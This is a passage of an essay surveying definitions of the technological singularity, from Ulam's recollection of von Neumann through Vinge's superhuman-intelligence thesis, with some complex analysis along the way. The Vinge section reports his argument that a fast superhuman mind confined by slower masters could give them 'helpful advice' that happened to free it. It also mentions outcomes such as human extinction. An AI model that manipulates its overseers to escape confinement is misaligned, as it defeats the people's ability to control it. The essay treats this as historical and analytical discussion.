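# The technological singularity as a break in human history: the competing definitions and how they differ

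## What a technological singularity is, and the questions that separate its definitions

The technological singularity is a proposed point or period at which technology ends human history as we know it. The idea dates from the 1950s, and mathematicians, science-fiction writers, inventors and philosophers have worked on it since. They agree that technology could change the human situation so deeply that the future would not continue from the past as the twentieth century did from the nineteenth. They disagree about what would cause the change, how fast it would happen, what would end, and whether anyone living before it could know what comes after.

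Two people who both expect a singularity may be expecting different events, because the word has several definitions. Anders Sandberg, in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, complains that the term has acquired "an unfortunately large number of meanings" and lists nine. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, sorts the uses by strictness. In the loose sense, ever faster technological change leads to consequences that nobody can predict. In the strict sense, speed and intelligence go to infinity. Chalmers prefers a moderate sense, in which intelligent machines design still more intelligent ones, whether or not anything becomes infinite. When the heads of several AI companies took up the word in 2026, Harsh Shivam observed in *AI singularity explained* that they were using the same vocabulary for different positions. According to The Week's *Have we reached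 the AI singularity?*, the scientist Gary Marcus complained that none of them had defined it.

### The word in mathematics and physics

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops being well behaved. The function 1/x, for example, equals 1 at x = 1, 10 at x = 0.1 and 1,000 at x = 0.001, and it grows without limit as x shrinks towards 0. It has no value at 0 itself, but it is defined again for negative x, and equals −1,000 at x = −0.001. Some singularities are milder. The absolute value of x (its size without any minus sign) is defined everywhere, but its graph has a sharp corner at 0, so it has no single slope there.

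Physicists use the word for places where a theory has a similar problem. General relativity, Einstein's theory of space, time and gravity, implies that some paths through spacetime end after a finite time and cannot be continued. Black holes generally contain such a singularity. An observer on one of these paths would "run out of world", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Singularities and Black Holes* (2009) puts it. Many physicists take this as a sign that the theory's description fails there, while others hope it points to phenomena unlike any yet seen. The Big Bang theory also leads to a singularity. It describes the history of the cosmos very well, but followed back about 13.77 billion years, it puts the whole universe into an infinitely tiny point. Live Science's *What is a singularity?* explains that physicists reject that conclusion and infer that general relativity is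 incomplete.

In general, a singularity is a point where a model that worked elsewhere stops giving usable answers. For history, the model is whatever people ordinarily rely on to think about the future: past experience, trend lines, and the assumption that humans will be making the decisions. A technological singularity would be the time when that model fails. Nothing has to become infinite for this to happen, and Sandberg regrets that the name has led people to think otherwise and dismiss the whole subject as physically impossible.

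The comparison leaves open why a model of human affairs would fail. Human affairs might have changed, or people might lack the knowledge to say what would happen next, and either can happen without the other. A couple expecting their first child know to within a few weeks when their life will change, and they can foresee much of the change, such as less sleep, less money and fewer evenings out. The same couple cannot find out whether it will rain on a particular afternoon two months away, but the rain won't change how they live. Some definitions of the singularity concern a change in how human beings live, others concern a limit on what they can foresee, and several writers expect the two together.

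### Superintelligence

Several of the definitions depend on superintelligence, meaning a mind of any origin that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every intellectual task. This wording follows the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), which includes scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills among those tasks. A program that beats every grandmaster at chess but can do nothing else is therefore not superintelligent. Bostrom also excludes companies and the scientific community, although they achieve things no individual could, because they are not intellects and do badly at many things one person can do easily, such as holding a conversation in real time.

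A superintelligence need not be a computer. Bostrom allows for networked machines or for brain tissue grown in culture, and leaves open whether such a mind would be conscious. Chalmers, who for the purposes of his argument measures intelligence wholly by behaviour, likewise notes that an artificial intelligence need not be a computational system at all. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, lists four routes to a greater-than-human mind:

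- computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent;
- large computer networks that, together with their users, "wake up" as a single entity;
- links between people and computers so close that the users themselves count as superhuman;
- biological improvement of the human intellect.

On the last two routes, the superhuman minds would be at least partly human. A network together with its users resembles the companies that Bostrom excludes, and it would meet his definition only if it came to think as one mind.

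Writers also differ on how intelligent a machine must be. Chalmers distinguishes "AI+", which is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, from "AI++", or superintelligence, which exceeds the most intelligent human by at least as much as that human exceeds a mouse. A machine could reach AI+ without ever reaching AI++. Writers also disagree about whether speed alone is enough. Chalmers assumes that a mind doesn't become more intelligent just by running faster, whereas Vinge counts a human-equivalent mind running at very high speed as a weak form of superhumanity.

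### Four questions

The definitions differ in how they answer four questions. What triggers the singularity? By what process does it happen? What ends or changes? What becomes unknowable afterwards, and to whom?

The trigger is the event or process that causes the singularity. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958), in the obituary *John von Neumann*, wrote of the accelerating progress of technology in general rather than any one invention. The statistician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, focused on a machine far cleverer than any human being, and Vinge widened this to greater-than-human minds of any kind. Suppose that unaided human scientists cured every disease and made energy almost free within ten years. Those ten years might qualify as a singularity if the trigger is technological progress in general, but not if it is a superhuman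 mind.

The process is what carries the change along once it has started. Technology may speed its own growth across the whole economy, or a machine may improve its own design over and over. It is easy to assume that some such acceleration must be at work wherever machines overtake people, but Sandberg describes a model, which he credits to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, that has none. Let human intelligence stay at a constant level X, and let machine intelligence grow in a straight line,

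Y(t) = a + bt,

where a is the machines' starting level, far below X, and b is the amount they gain each year. Machines draw level at t = (X − a)/b and pass on beyond, at the same pace as ever. People notice differences near their own level much more than differences far below it, so the machines would seem to stand still for a long time and then to leap. The example has a superhuman mind for its trigger and only steady growth for its process, which is why the two need separate questions.

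Processes also differ in scale and speed. Sandberg distinguishes a local singularity, in which one system or a small group suddenly gains capability, from a global one that involves the whole economy. The change might run at the speed of computation, at the pace of hardware development, or over a human lifetime or longer. Writers also disagree on whether the word "singularity" should refer to a moment, a process or a long historical trend.

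The definitions differ on the outcome, meaning what ends or changes. Ulam said that human affairs as people know them could not continue. Good foresaw an end to the need for human invention. Vinge expected the end of the human era, and other writers mean a new form of social organisation or a change in the rate of growth. These outcomes differ in scale, and most leave open what happens to human beings. Chalmers writes that an intelligence explosion could cure all known diseases and end poverty, but could also end the human race.

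Claims that the future is unknowable differ most in how much they cover. A writer may hold that people today cannot predict the date, the technology, or anything about life afterwards. Good declined to guess the principles on which the later machines would work, since machines would be designing them, which is a much narrower claim than that the whole future is unpredictable. A prediction horizon is a time beyond which people today cannot usefully predict events, and it is always relative to a particular observer. A future that nobody can foresee from the present may be clear to those who live in it, or to a superintelligence but not to the human beings alongside it. The SF Encyclopedia's *Singularity* entry records that some commentators think life with the internet and mobile phones is already beyond anything earlier versions of our culture could have predicted, so that a singularity of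 some sort has already happened, even though the people living through it find it ordinary.

Most of Sandberg's nine meanings answer only one or two of the four questions:

| Sandberg's meaning | What it amounts to | Question it chiefly answers |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology grows exponentially or faster, and the economy and society change with it | Process |
| Self-improving technology | Better technology speeds the development of still better technology | Process |
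| Intelligence explosion | Smarter systems improve themselves in a strong feedback loop | Trigger and process |
| Emergence of superintelligence | A mind far beyond the human level comes into being | Trigger |
| Prediction horizon | Rapid change or superhuman minds make the future impossible to predict from present knowledge | What becomes unknowable |
| Phase transition | Life shifts to a new form of organisation, for example with posthumans succeeding humanity | Outcome |
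| Complexity disaster | Growing interconnection raises both rewards and instability until a crisis comes | Process and outcome |
| Inflexion point | Growth follows an S-shaped curve and passes from speeding up to slowing down | Outcome |
| Infinite progress | The rate of progress in some field reaches infinity in a finite time | Process |

Sandberg adds that few people, if any, find infinite progress plausible. He says the three main families of definitions are accelerating change, the prediction horizon, and the intelligence explosion that leads to superintelligence. Because these address different questions, a person can consistently accept one and reject another, or believe all three. Sandberg complains that writers often conflate them, assuming that things that would probably happen together must do so.

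### Chronology

- 1958: Ulam recalls a conversation with John von Neumann about an approaching "essential singularity" in human history.
- 1965: Good predicts an "intelligence explosion" once machines can design better machines.
- 1983: Vinge, in the magazine *Omni*, applies the word to the creation of minds greater than our own, the earliest use listed in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry.
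- 1993: Vinge sets out the idea at length for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored, and expects the event between 2005 and 2030.
- 2005: The inventor Ray Kurzweil publishes *The Singularity Is Near*, which Chalmers credits, along with Vinge's essay, with spreading the term.
- May 2026: Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, places humanity "in the foothills of the singularity", as Shivam reports.
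- July 2026: "We're now, like, in the singularity," Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, remarks on a podcast, according to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026).
- November 2026: Elon Musk announces that superintelligence has arrived and adds "Welcome to the Singularity", a message reported in El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026).

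## Von Neumann and Ulam: an essential singularity in human history

The oldest definition of the singularity appears in Stanislaw Ulam's obituary of John von Neumann, written for the American Mathematical Society. Von Neumann, who died in February 1957, was a Hungarian-born mathematician who founded game theory and did much to shape the electronic computer. Ulam, his friend for some twenty-five years, recalls a conversation between them about the "ever accelerating progress of technology" and about changes in the way people live. These seemed to be leading towards "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which "human affairs, as we know them, could not continue".

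### The sentence and its wording

Later writers usually credit these words to von Neumann. *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) presents them as a forecast by von Neumann that people regard as the origin of the term. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, write more cautiously that he "is said to have noted" the point in conversation, but they also give the words as his. Donoho (2023), in *Data Science at the Singularity*, copies a version from Kurzweil's 2005 book that opens with "The history of technology" and ends with "cannot continue". It omits the changes in the mode of human life, which were half the subject of the conversation.

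Ulam does not present the sentence about the singularity as a quotation, though he puts von Neumann's words in quotation marks in the sentence just before it. He doesn't date the conversation or say who compared history to a function with a singularity. The comparison may be von Neumann's, or Ulam's own way of summing up their conversation.

The singularity sentence appears word for word in the first draft, which Ulam sent on 30 December 1957 to the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, director of the institute in Princeton where von Neumann had worked (Oppenheimer and Ulam, 1958). The wording therefore did not come from an editor. Oppenheimer replied that he would not change a word, and Ulam left the sentence alone while revising others near it. Ulam also told Oppenheimer that he had written the draft in haste, which is a reason not to read too much into any one term.

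Ulam names no particular invention when he writes of the "ever accelerating progress of technology", although computing was an obvious candidate. Elsewhere in the obituary he spends pages on von Neumann's work on computing machines and on automata, the mathematical theory of self-acting mechanisms, in which von Neumann drew on the workings of the nervous system. He never connects this work with the singularity, and Vinge later remarked that von Neumann seemed to have only normal progress in mind. Ulam does single out nuclear energy as transforming. He reports that von Neumann believed its release would change human society more profoundly than any technological discovery in "the previous history of the race". The singularity sentence contains a very similar phrase.

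Ulam's phrase "gives the appearance of approaching" describes how things look. He offers no measure of progress and no date, and he doesn't assert that humanity will reach the singularity. Half a century earlier, the historian Henry Adams had made a much bolder claim. According to Fisher and Severini, Adams extrapolated from the doubling rate of coal extraction and predicted that technological progress would look like "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Later readers have interpreted Ulam's sentence with similar precision. Fisher and Severini take the term to mean exponential progress nearing something like a vertical limit, while Donoho reads the sentence as describing an explicit moment when the time between notable events drops to zero. Ulam mentions neither a curve nor an interval between events, and other people devised the growth formulas that reach infinity on a particular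 date.

The last clause makes the strongest claim. "Could not continue" means that the present way of living would become impossible, not just that people would give it up. But "as we know them" limits what ends to the familiar form of human affairs. The sentence is compatible with people surviving and living in some other way, whether better or worse.

In the sentence before it, Ulam recalls von Neumann's fear that civilisation might come to value abstract science less: "The interests of humanity may change, the present curiosities in science may cease", and quite other things might occupy people's minds. If Ulam meant the two sentences to go together, the break in history might include the loss of the curiosity that had been driving technology, and so be a change in what people care about more than in what they can do. But the page is a series of recollections and turns next to von Neumann's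 sense of humour, so the order of the sentences is weak evidence of a connection.

### Von Neumann's essay of 1955

Von Neumann's essay *Can We Survive Technology?*, which Ulam cites in the obituary, is a better guide to von Neumann's own thinking. In the essay, published in *Fortune* in June 1955, he describes a crisis caused by technology outgrowing the earth.

Von Neumann argued that since the eighteenth century, industry had provided cheaper energy, better means of control and faster communications, each of which made the others more effective. He thought people had mostly used the gain in speed to do larger things in the same time, rather than the same things sooner, because human reaction times and habits fix how long most activities take. Armies, markets and states therefore grew. As long as there was more territory to take in and more of the world to unite politically, this growth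 absorbed the tensions that technology caused. By the middle of the twentieth century there was hardly any room left to grow. By 1940, even the larger countries of continental western Europe were too small to fight as independent military units. He wrote that existing nations would soon be as unstable in war as a country the size of Manhattan would have been against the weapons of 1900.

Von Neumann expected the pressure to rise. Energy might become free, like air, within a few decades. People would learn to alter the climate, which would tie every nation's affairs to every other's more thoroughly than the threat of nuclear war had. Automation would spread too, but he treated computers purely as instruments of calculation, planning and industrial control, and never suggested that one might think or invent for itself. In *Defense in Atomic War*, reprinted in the same collection, he estimated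 that computers' overall capacity had nearly doubled every year since 1945, or grown about a thousandfold in ten years, but he did not infer from this that history was about to break.

Von Neumann is more explicit than Ulam about the limits of foresight. He writes that "nobody can say" when or how the crisis will end, or what will follow it, and that it would be presumptuous to answer firmly whether war will come before 1980. He also considers the political and social changes that technology causes "not a priori predictable", and says most first guesses about them turn out wrong. But he bases that last judgement on experience of smaller technological changes than the ones he expects. If people could not predict the effects of even those smaller changes, then unpredictability is normal with new technology and does not mark a special point in history. He is still willing to forecast the technologies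 themselves 25 years ahead.

Von Neumann did not expect the worst either. He argued that a ban on dangerous technology would fail because useful and harmful techniques lie too close together for anyone to separate them. People would have to rely on day-to-day judgement and new political forms instead. He noted that humanity had been through similar tests and seemed to have an inborn ability to come through them "after varying amounts of trouble".

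In both the essay and the obituary, technology is accelerating and existing arrangements cannot last. If Ulam's sentence condenses the same line of thought, then a world of separate nations with room to expand "could not continue" because the planet is finite, and nothing goes to infinity. This connection is an inference, since the conversation could have taken place years earlier and been about something else. The same uncertainty affects Donoho's suggestion that von Neumann was gloomy at the time because he was dying and feared Soviet weapons. Doctors discovered the illness in the summer of 1955, when von Neumann and Ulam had been friends for over twenty years.

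### Essential singularities in mathematics

"Essential singularity" is also a technical term, and any mathematician of the time would have recognised it. It belongs to complex analysis, the study of functions of complex numbers. A complex number has the form x + iy, where i is the square root of −1, and it marks a point in a plane, x units across and y units up. A function is holomorphic in a region of this plane if it has a derivative at every point there, the same from whichever direction one approaches. Where a function is holomorphic all over a small disc except at the centre, the centre is an isolated singularity. *Classification of Singularities*, in A First Course in Complex Analysis, distinguishes three kinds:

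- A *removable* singularity is a gap that a single value would fill. The function (e^z − 1)/z has no value at z = 0, where the formula gives 0/0. It is about 1.05 at z = 0.1 and about 1.005 at z = 0.01, and setting it to 1 at z = 0 repairs it completely.
- At a *pole*, the size of the function grows without limit from every direction. The size of 1/z⁴ is 10,000 at every point a distance of 0.1 from zero, and 100 million at a distance of 0.01.
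- An *essential* singularity is any isolated singularity that is neither removable nor a pole. Near it the function approaches no limit, finite or infinite.

The standard example of an essential singularity is e^(1/z) at z = 0. What the function does there depends on the direction of approach:

| Direction of approach | Value of z | Value of e^(1/z) |
|---|---|---|
| From the positive side | 0.1 | about 22,000 |
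| | 0.01 | about 2.7 × 10⁴³ |
| From the negative side | −0.1 | about 0.000045 |
| | −0.01 | about 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |
| Along the imaginary axis | 1/(2πi), at a distance of 0.159 | exactly 1 |
| | 1/(20πi), at a distance of 0.0159 | exactly 1 |

The function grows without bound on one side of zero and falls to 0 on the other. The last two rows come from a general rule. When z = 1/(2πik), with k any whole number except 0, 1/z = 2πik and e^(2πik) = 1. These points approach zero as k grows, so the function keeps returning to 1 closer and closer to the singularity. Between one such point and the next, its value moves once around a circle of radius 1, passing through −1.

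The function e^(1/z) takes not only the value 1 but every nonzero value, including 5, −300 and 2 + 7i, infinitely often in any disc around zero, however small. For any nonzero number w, we can solve e^(1/z) = w by taking a logarithm L of w and setting z = 1/(L + 2πik). Each whole number k gives a solution (except where the denominator is 0), and the solutions approach zero as k grows. The function never takes the value 0, because no power of e is 0.

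All essential singularities behave like this. The great Picard theorem states that in every disc around one, however small, the function takes every complex value infinitely often, with at most one exception. The weaker Casorati–Weierstrass theorem states that the values in any such disc come as close as one likes to every complex number. Ustinovskiy (2019) proves the weaker theorem in *Lecture 9*. Suppose that near the singularity the values of f stayed at least some fixed distance from a number w. Then 1/(f − w) would be bounded there, so its singularity would be removable. Let g be the function with that singularity removed. Since f = w + 1/g, f would have a pole if g were 0 at that point, and a removable singularity otherwise. Both cases contradict the assumption that the singularity of f is essential.

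### Analytic continuation

Von Neumann knew history so well that on a drive through the American South he amazed his companions with the smallest details of Civil War battles. A page after the singularity sentence, Ulam writes that this knowledge shaped von Neumann's views of the future "by inducing a sort of analytic continuation", another term from complex analysis.

Analytic continuation extends a function beyond the region where it is first defined. For example, the infinite sum 1 + z + z² + z³ + … equals 2 at z = 0.5, but at z = 3 its terms keep growing and it has no total. Wherever the sum has a total, it equals 1/(1 − z), a formula that is defined everywhere except at z = 1 and gives −½ at z = 3. This is the only holomorphic function on that larger region that agrees with the sum, so the sum's values near zero determine the continuation's value at z = 3.

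Where no such formula is available, one can extend the function in steps. Its value and all its derivatives at one point give a power series that holds in a disc reaching as far as the nearest singularity. Repeating the procedure from a point near the edge of that disc gives a new disc that covers some additional area. The result is unique because two holomorphic functions that agree along a short arc agree throughout any connected region where both are holomorphic. Smooth functions in general lack this property. Brilliant's *Analytical Continuation* notes that a continuous function has infinitely many continuous extensions, whereas the information at any single point of an analytic function determines the whole function.

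This picture flatters forecasting, because it implies that someone who knows one stretch of history well enough can work out the rest. Ulam qualifies it with "a sort of", and the record he gives is mixed. Most of von Neumann's guesses about the approach and course of the Second World War were right. After the war he thought another calamity was extremely likely, almost immediately. None came, so his forecast failed even though no singularity had intervened. Ulam suspects that von Neumann took too rational a view of the causes of events, possibly under the influence of game theory.

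### Testing the technical reading

If the two mathematical terms belong together, Ulam's sentence is a claim about prediction. On this reading, von Neumann foresees events by continuing the past, but ahead lies a point where history, treated as a function, has no limit, so no trend determines what comes next. This reading has some support. Both men were mathematicians, the obituary was for mathematicians, and Ulam mentions von Neumann's habit of commenting on history "with a mathematician's formulation". The verb "continue" in Ulam's sentence also fits this reading.

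The function e^(1/x) shows what such a history might be like, if x stands for time and the singularity falls at x = 0. Someone living at x = −0.01 sees a quantity that is almost zero and levelling out, and would extrapolate that it will stay near zero. Just after x = 0, it is astronomically large. But a function that equals e^(1/x) before x = 0 and 0 from then on is also perfectly smooth, so the same past would be compatible with either future.

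However, the example doesn't match Ulam's description, because its quantity shrinks toward zero as the singularity approaches, while the history he describes speeds up. Reversing the sign, to e^(−1/x), gives a quantity that soars before x = 0 and is almost nothing just after it. But a quantity can soar in the same way on the approach to a pole. A singularity is essential because different directions of approach give different results. People living through history can approach only from the past, so an accelerating trend could never give them grounds for calling the singularity ahead essential.

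An essential singularity is also less of a barrier than the technical reading requires. At z = −0.1, e^(1/z) is about 0.000045. Along a half-circle through the plane to z = 0.1, the size of the function rises smoothly, passing 1 at the top of the arc and reaching about 22,000 at the end. The continuation never breaks down, and the values on the left completely determine those on the right. Going round a singularity can change the result. In MathWorld's example, the square root changes sign after a full circuit of zero, but e^(1/z) returns to its original value. The detour needs a second dimension, however, and time has only one, so an observer of history would have to go straight through. A mathematician who wanted an exact image for the end of prediction could have used the "natural barrier" that some functions have, an unbroken line of singularities that no chain of discs can cross.

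Nothing shows that either man meant the technical term. Both used "essential" as an ordinary word elsewhere. Ulam writes in the same obituary of the "essential result" of a paper on algebra, and von Neumann's 1955 essay has an "essential safety factor". "Some essential singularity" may mean only some fundamental break. It may also be partly a joke, because Ulam turns next to von Neumann's humour, including his liking for statements "true only in the vacuous set", meaning true because there is nothing for them to apply to.

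Donoho reads both "essential singularity" and "could not continue" as language from complex analysis, and thinks both overdramatise. He would have preferred a forecast of "a new era of unprecedented rapid change". He also points out that a singularity can be as mild as a break in behaviour, and Ulam's sentence makes good sense on that looser meaning. *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) raises the objection that the technological singularity is not a mathematical singularity. That is a fair reply to anyone who derives conclusions about the future from the mathematics, but Ulam does not do so.

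### The end of a way of life, or the end of prediction

Readers can therefore take the sentence as predicting the end of a way of life or the end of foresight. The grammar favours the first reading, because the subject of "could not continue" is "human affairs", and the sentence doesn't mention anyone's ability to predict them. "As we know them" describes the present form of those affairs, as in "the end of the world as we know it", and doesn't refer to the limits of knowledge.

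One claim can be true without the other, as the examples of the expectant couple and the weather showed. Von Neumann's essay describes foresight failing without a way of life ending. He held that nobody could predict the political effects of even modest inventions, although human affairs had continued through all of them.

The prediction reading follows only in part from the other reading. People forecast by assuming that most of what they know will persist, so if the familiar form of life becomes impossible, forecasts that depend on it will fail. People might still foresee the new way of life by other means, such as reasoning about the technology that caused it. The claim that the future is closed to prediction altogether has to draw on the mathematics of essential singularities, which Ulam may not have had in mind and which doesn't yield that conclusion. His text supports the idea that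 accelerating technology brings on a break in how people live, but it leaves open how much of what follows anyone could know.

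## Vinge: superhuman intelligence and the wall across the future

Vernor Vinge gave the singularity a definite trigger, which Ulam had not done, and claimed outright that people could not know what would follow it. In a 2001 interview excerpted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, he recalls realizing on a scientific panel in 1982 that a machine as intelligent as a human being would very soon make everything different. He reasoned that "the creative impetus would not be from us", so the results would be in some sense unknowable. He first used the phrase "technological singularity" on that panel.

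### The article of 1983

Vinge, who taught mathematics at San Diego State University, published the idea in January 1983 in a piece of about 900 words for *Omni*. He predicted that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that human history would then reach a kind of singularity. He called it as impenetrable as "the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole" and expected the world to pass "far beyond our understanding".

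Vinge's claim is stronger than saying that the future is hard to predict. A person from 1800 could not have foreseen the telephone but could have learned to use one in an afternoon. Vinge meant that people might not understand the future world even while living in it. Ten years later he imagined a best case in which superhuman machines willingly serve humanity, and even then he expected "a new universe we never really understood".

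### The essay of 1993

In his essay for the NASA symposium, Vinge compared the coming change to the rise of human life on Earth. Technology would cause it by creating entities with greater than human intelligence, through any of four routes: computers, networks, human–computer interfaces or biology. He thought building on human beings, which he called intelligence amplification, would probably be much easier than the AI project most people imagine, because the hardest development problems are already solved in humans. He believed that a person with a doctorate and a good computer workstation could already get top marks in any written intelligence test.

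Vinge had hoped that amplifying human intelligence would also prove safer, but he ended up unsure. Millions of years of evolution have made humans rivals, so a mind built from scratch might be gentler than an enhanced person. Enhancing individuals would also create "a rather sinister elite".

Vinge expected superhuman intelligence within thirty years because computer hardware had improved at a steady rate for decades and three of the four routes depend on it. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out to him that AI enthusiasts had been saying the same for the past thirty years, so Vinge gave specific dates. He would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030.

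At a workshop in August 1992, most participants accepted the roboticist Hans Moravec's estimate that computers would match the raw power of the brain in ten to forty years, or between 2002 and 2032, which is close to Vinge's own range. One minority thought the largest computers were already within a factor of 1,000 of the brain. Another suspected that single neurons do much more computing than most people believed, in which case the gap might be as large as a factor of ten billion. If hardware doubled in power every eighteen months, the smaller gap would close in 15 years and the larger one in about 50.

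Vinge was less exact when Kelly (1995) interviewed him for *Singular Visionary*, saying that the singularity would come within fifty years if his ideas were true. He later returned to his original limit. In an interview quoted in *A Finite Future* (2011), he said he would be surprised if it had not happened by 2030, barring a catastrophe such as nuclear war.

Vinge argues that once superhuman minds are doing the research, progress will speed up, and they may create still more intelligent minds on a shorter timescale. He credits this idea to Good and adds an analogy from evolution. Animals adapt mostly through natural selection, in which solutions are tested in the real world and many animals die. Humans can ask "what if?" in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that run such simulations faster still would surpass humans by as much as humans surpass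 other animals.

He expected the change to be quicker than any earlier technical revolution, but his definition did not specify a speed. Later, in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, Vinge (2005) distinguished a hard takeoff, which might last less than 100 hours and come without obvious warning, from a soft takeoff, which would take years. People might argue about when a soft takeoff had begun and ended. He found it difficult to be optimistic about a hard takeoff, which would be more like an earthquake than a social change and leave no time to plan.

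Vinge calls the outcome the end of the human era, meaning that humans would lose their leading place. His closest comparison is again the rise of humans among the animals. Many animals survived that rise, but they no longer determine what happens on Earth. Human extinction is one possibility, and he could imagine others that frightened him more. Superhuman minds would still have uses for minds of about human ability, and might build or keep some for narrow, menial work. At the other extreme, humans might become their own successors and treat kindly those who chose to stay unaltered. Because the phrase covers all these possibilities, it gives little idea of how people would fare.

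### The difference from von Neumann

Vinge quotes Ulam's sentence but thinks von Neumann was "still thinking of normal progress". For Vinge, superhumanity is "the essence of the Singularity". Without it, he writes, there would be a glut of technical riches that nobody ever properly absorbed. In 1998 he extended this argument to nanotechnology, the building of materials and machines atom by atom. If only ordinary human minds used it, he argued, it would produce tools and design problems so complex that overall progress would level off.

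In the 2001 interview, Vinge thought von Neumann had also expected an unknowable situation, brought on by very advanced technology, whereas his own reason was that "technology creates something that is smarter than human". The contrast between the two causes is sound, but Vinge makes von Neumann's idea more like his own than the evidence allows, because Ulam's sentence contains nothing about what anyone could know.

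Other writers soon blurred that contrast. In 1989 a story by Marc Stiegler in the magazine *Analog* credited the singularity to "Vernor and Vinge", as though they were two people, and described it as a time when technology changes so fast that trying to keep up overwhelms everyone. This description left out superhuman minds, which made it closer to Ulam's idea. The novelist and critic Broderick (2012) complains of the reverse problem, that scholars often give Vinge too little credit by tracing the idea to Ulam and Good.

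### Weak and strong superhumanity

Vinge distinguishes two ways for a mind to be superhuman. A weakly superhuman mind is like a human mind but runs faster. He uses this idea to argue against the engineer Eric Drexler, who thought people could confine superhuman machines and safely examine their results. Vinge asks the reader to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly and allow only limited contact with the outside. Over years of the prisoner's time, he argues, the prisoner could surely give them "helpful advice" that happened to set the prisoner free.

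At that ratio, a year of thought takes about 32 seconds of the masters' time. Vinge guesses that such a mind would burn out in a few weeks of outside time. Two weeks outside would be about 38,000 years for the mind. Elsewhere in the essay he writes that any mind whose capacity never grows would, after a few thousand years, resemble a repeating tape loop more than a person.

Strong superhumanity is a difference in kind. Vinge finds it hard to describe exactly, and explains it with the example of a dog whose mind runs enormously faster. He asks whether "a thousand years of doggy living" would give the dog any human insight. At a millionfold speed, those years would pass in less than nine hours, and the dog would have much more experience but still be a dog. The result might be different if its mind were cleverly rewired before being sped up. A strongly superhuman mind would differ from a human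 mind as the rewired mind differs from an ordinary dog's.

Vinge's claim that the future is unknowable depends on strong superhumanity. A weakly superhuman mind reaches conclusions that human beings could have reached with enough time. It might produce 10,000 years of science in a few days, and although no one could have predicted the results, a patient reader could understand them. A strongly superhuman mind would be beyond us in the way that a human argument is beyond a dog, however long the dog has to consider it. Weak superhumanity might therefore be enough to end the human era, since fast minds could outmanoeuvre slow ones, and still leave a world that people could understand. Vinge complains that most speculation about superintelligence assumes the weak kind, and argues that the best guesses about what follows the singularity come from thinking about the strong kind.

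Fast minds might also use their extra centuries of thought to work out the rewiring. That would fit Vinge's expectation that each generation of minds creates a more intelligent one, but it assumes that more speed eventually yields a better design. If it never does, the weak kind of superhuman intelligence could exist without the strong kind.

Vinge begins his description of strongly superhuman minds with communication. Speech and writing carry far less information per second than moves within a brain. Strongly superhuman minds could probably communicate at much higher rates, and vary the rate as they pleased. They could then copy parts of one mind and merge them with another, and a self could grow or shrink to fit the problem it was working on. Vinge thinks the new era would not fit ordinary ideas of good and evil, because those ideas assume separate, unchanging minds that exchange little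 information.

Growth would make even a person's own future strange. When Kelly suggested that growing into something far greater sounded more like birth than death, Vinge compared it to diluting a thimbleful of indigo dye. The dye turns a bathtub of water quite blue, and some blue remains when the bathtub is emptied into a swimming pool. Eventually, the growth is like pouring the thimbleful into the Atlantic.

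These are fairly detailed predictions about a world that Vinge told Kelly was "completely unknowable". He told Reason that events after the singularity are as unimaginable to us "as opera is to a flatworm", but in his 2005 talks he said only that what comes afterwards is "intrinsically less knowable" than before. In 1998 he had already conceded to critics that the milder claim was easier to defend, though he kept the stronger one as an intuition. His account of merging minds fits the milder claim better, because it gives some general features of the new world but not what anyone in it would do.

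### The opaque wall

Vinge first met the problem while writing fiction. His story "Bookworm, Run!" (1966) is about a chimpanzee whose intelligence has been raised to the human level. When he then tried to sell a story about a human whose intelligence had been raised in the same way, the editor John W. Campbell rejected it and wrote that Vinge couldn't write this story, and neither could anyone else.

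In 1983 Vinge wrote in *Omni* that the singularity troubled a number of his fellow science fiction writers. To set a story more than a century ahead, he said, an author needed a nuclear war in between to keep the world intelligible. His 1993 essay contains the best-known image from this part of his theory, "an opaque wall across the future", which he said was felt by writers of "hard" science fiction, who try to work out in detail what technology could do. Earlier writers had been able to place their wildest inventions millions of years away, but now careful extrapolation led to something unknowable in the near future. By 1993, he wrote, even interplanetary empires seemed to belong to the post-human future, as galactic empires once had.

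Vinge places the wall at a particular event, the arrival of superhuman minds. He could therefore extrapolate computer hardware up to that event, and even name the years in which he expected it, while declining to say what would follow. He could not have done this if uncertainty simply grew the further ahead he looked.

In his novel *Marooned in Realtime* (1986), the characters have spent the critical years sealed in bubbles where time stands still, and they come out to find the Earth empty. They never learn what happened to everyone, but from what remains they learn that innovations that used to take years were taking months and then days, until the record stops. In a passage quoted by the Long Now Foundation, they call this event the Singularity and describe it as a place where "extrapolation breaks down" and only new models will work.

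In a later revision of the essay, Vinge mentions a "bag of tricks" that authors used to keep writing, such as denying that superhuman machines are possible or keeping them at a safe distance from the plot. He used such tricks himself, setting much of his later fiction in a "Slow Zone", a region of the galaxy where superhuman intelligence can't arise and human technology reaches its limit within a few centuries. He told Strange Horizons that he found it hard to imagine a plausible interstellar civilisation that had not yet had its singularity.

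The novelists' experience is evidence of a difficulty, but part of that difficulty is specific to writing novels. A story needs characters whose reasons the reader can follow, and the author has to invent those reasons. A forecaster who only wants to know whether superhuman minds would use more energy or leave the Earth doesn't need to reproduce their thinking, so Campbell's rule applies only indirectly to forecasting.

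### If software fails to keep up

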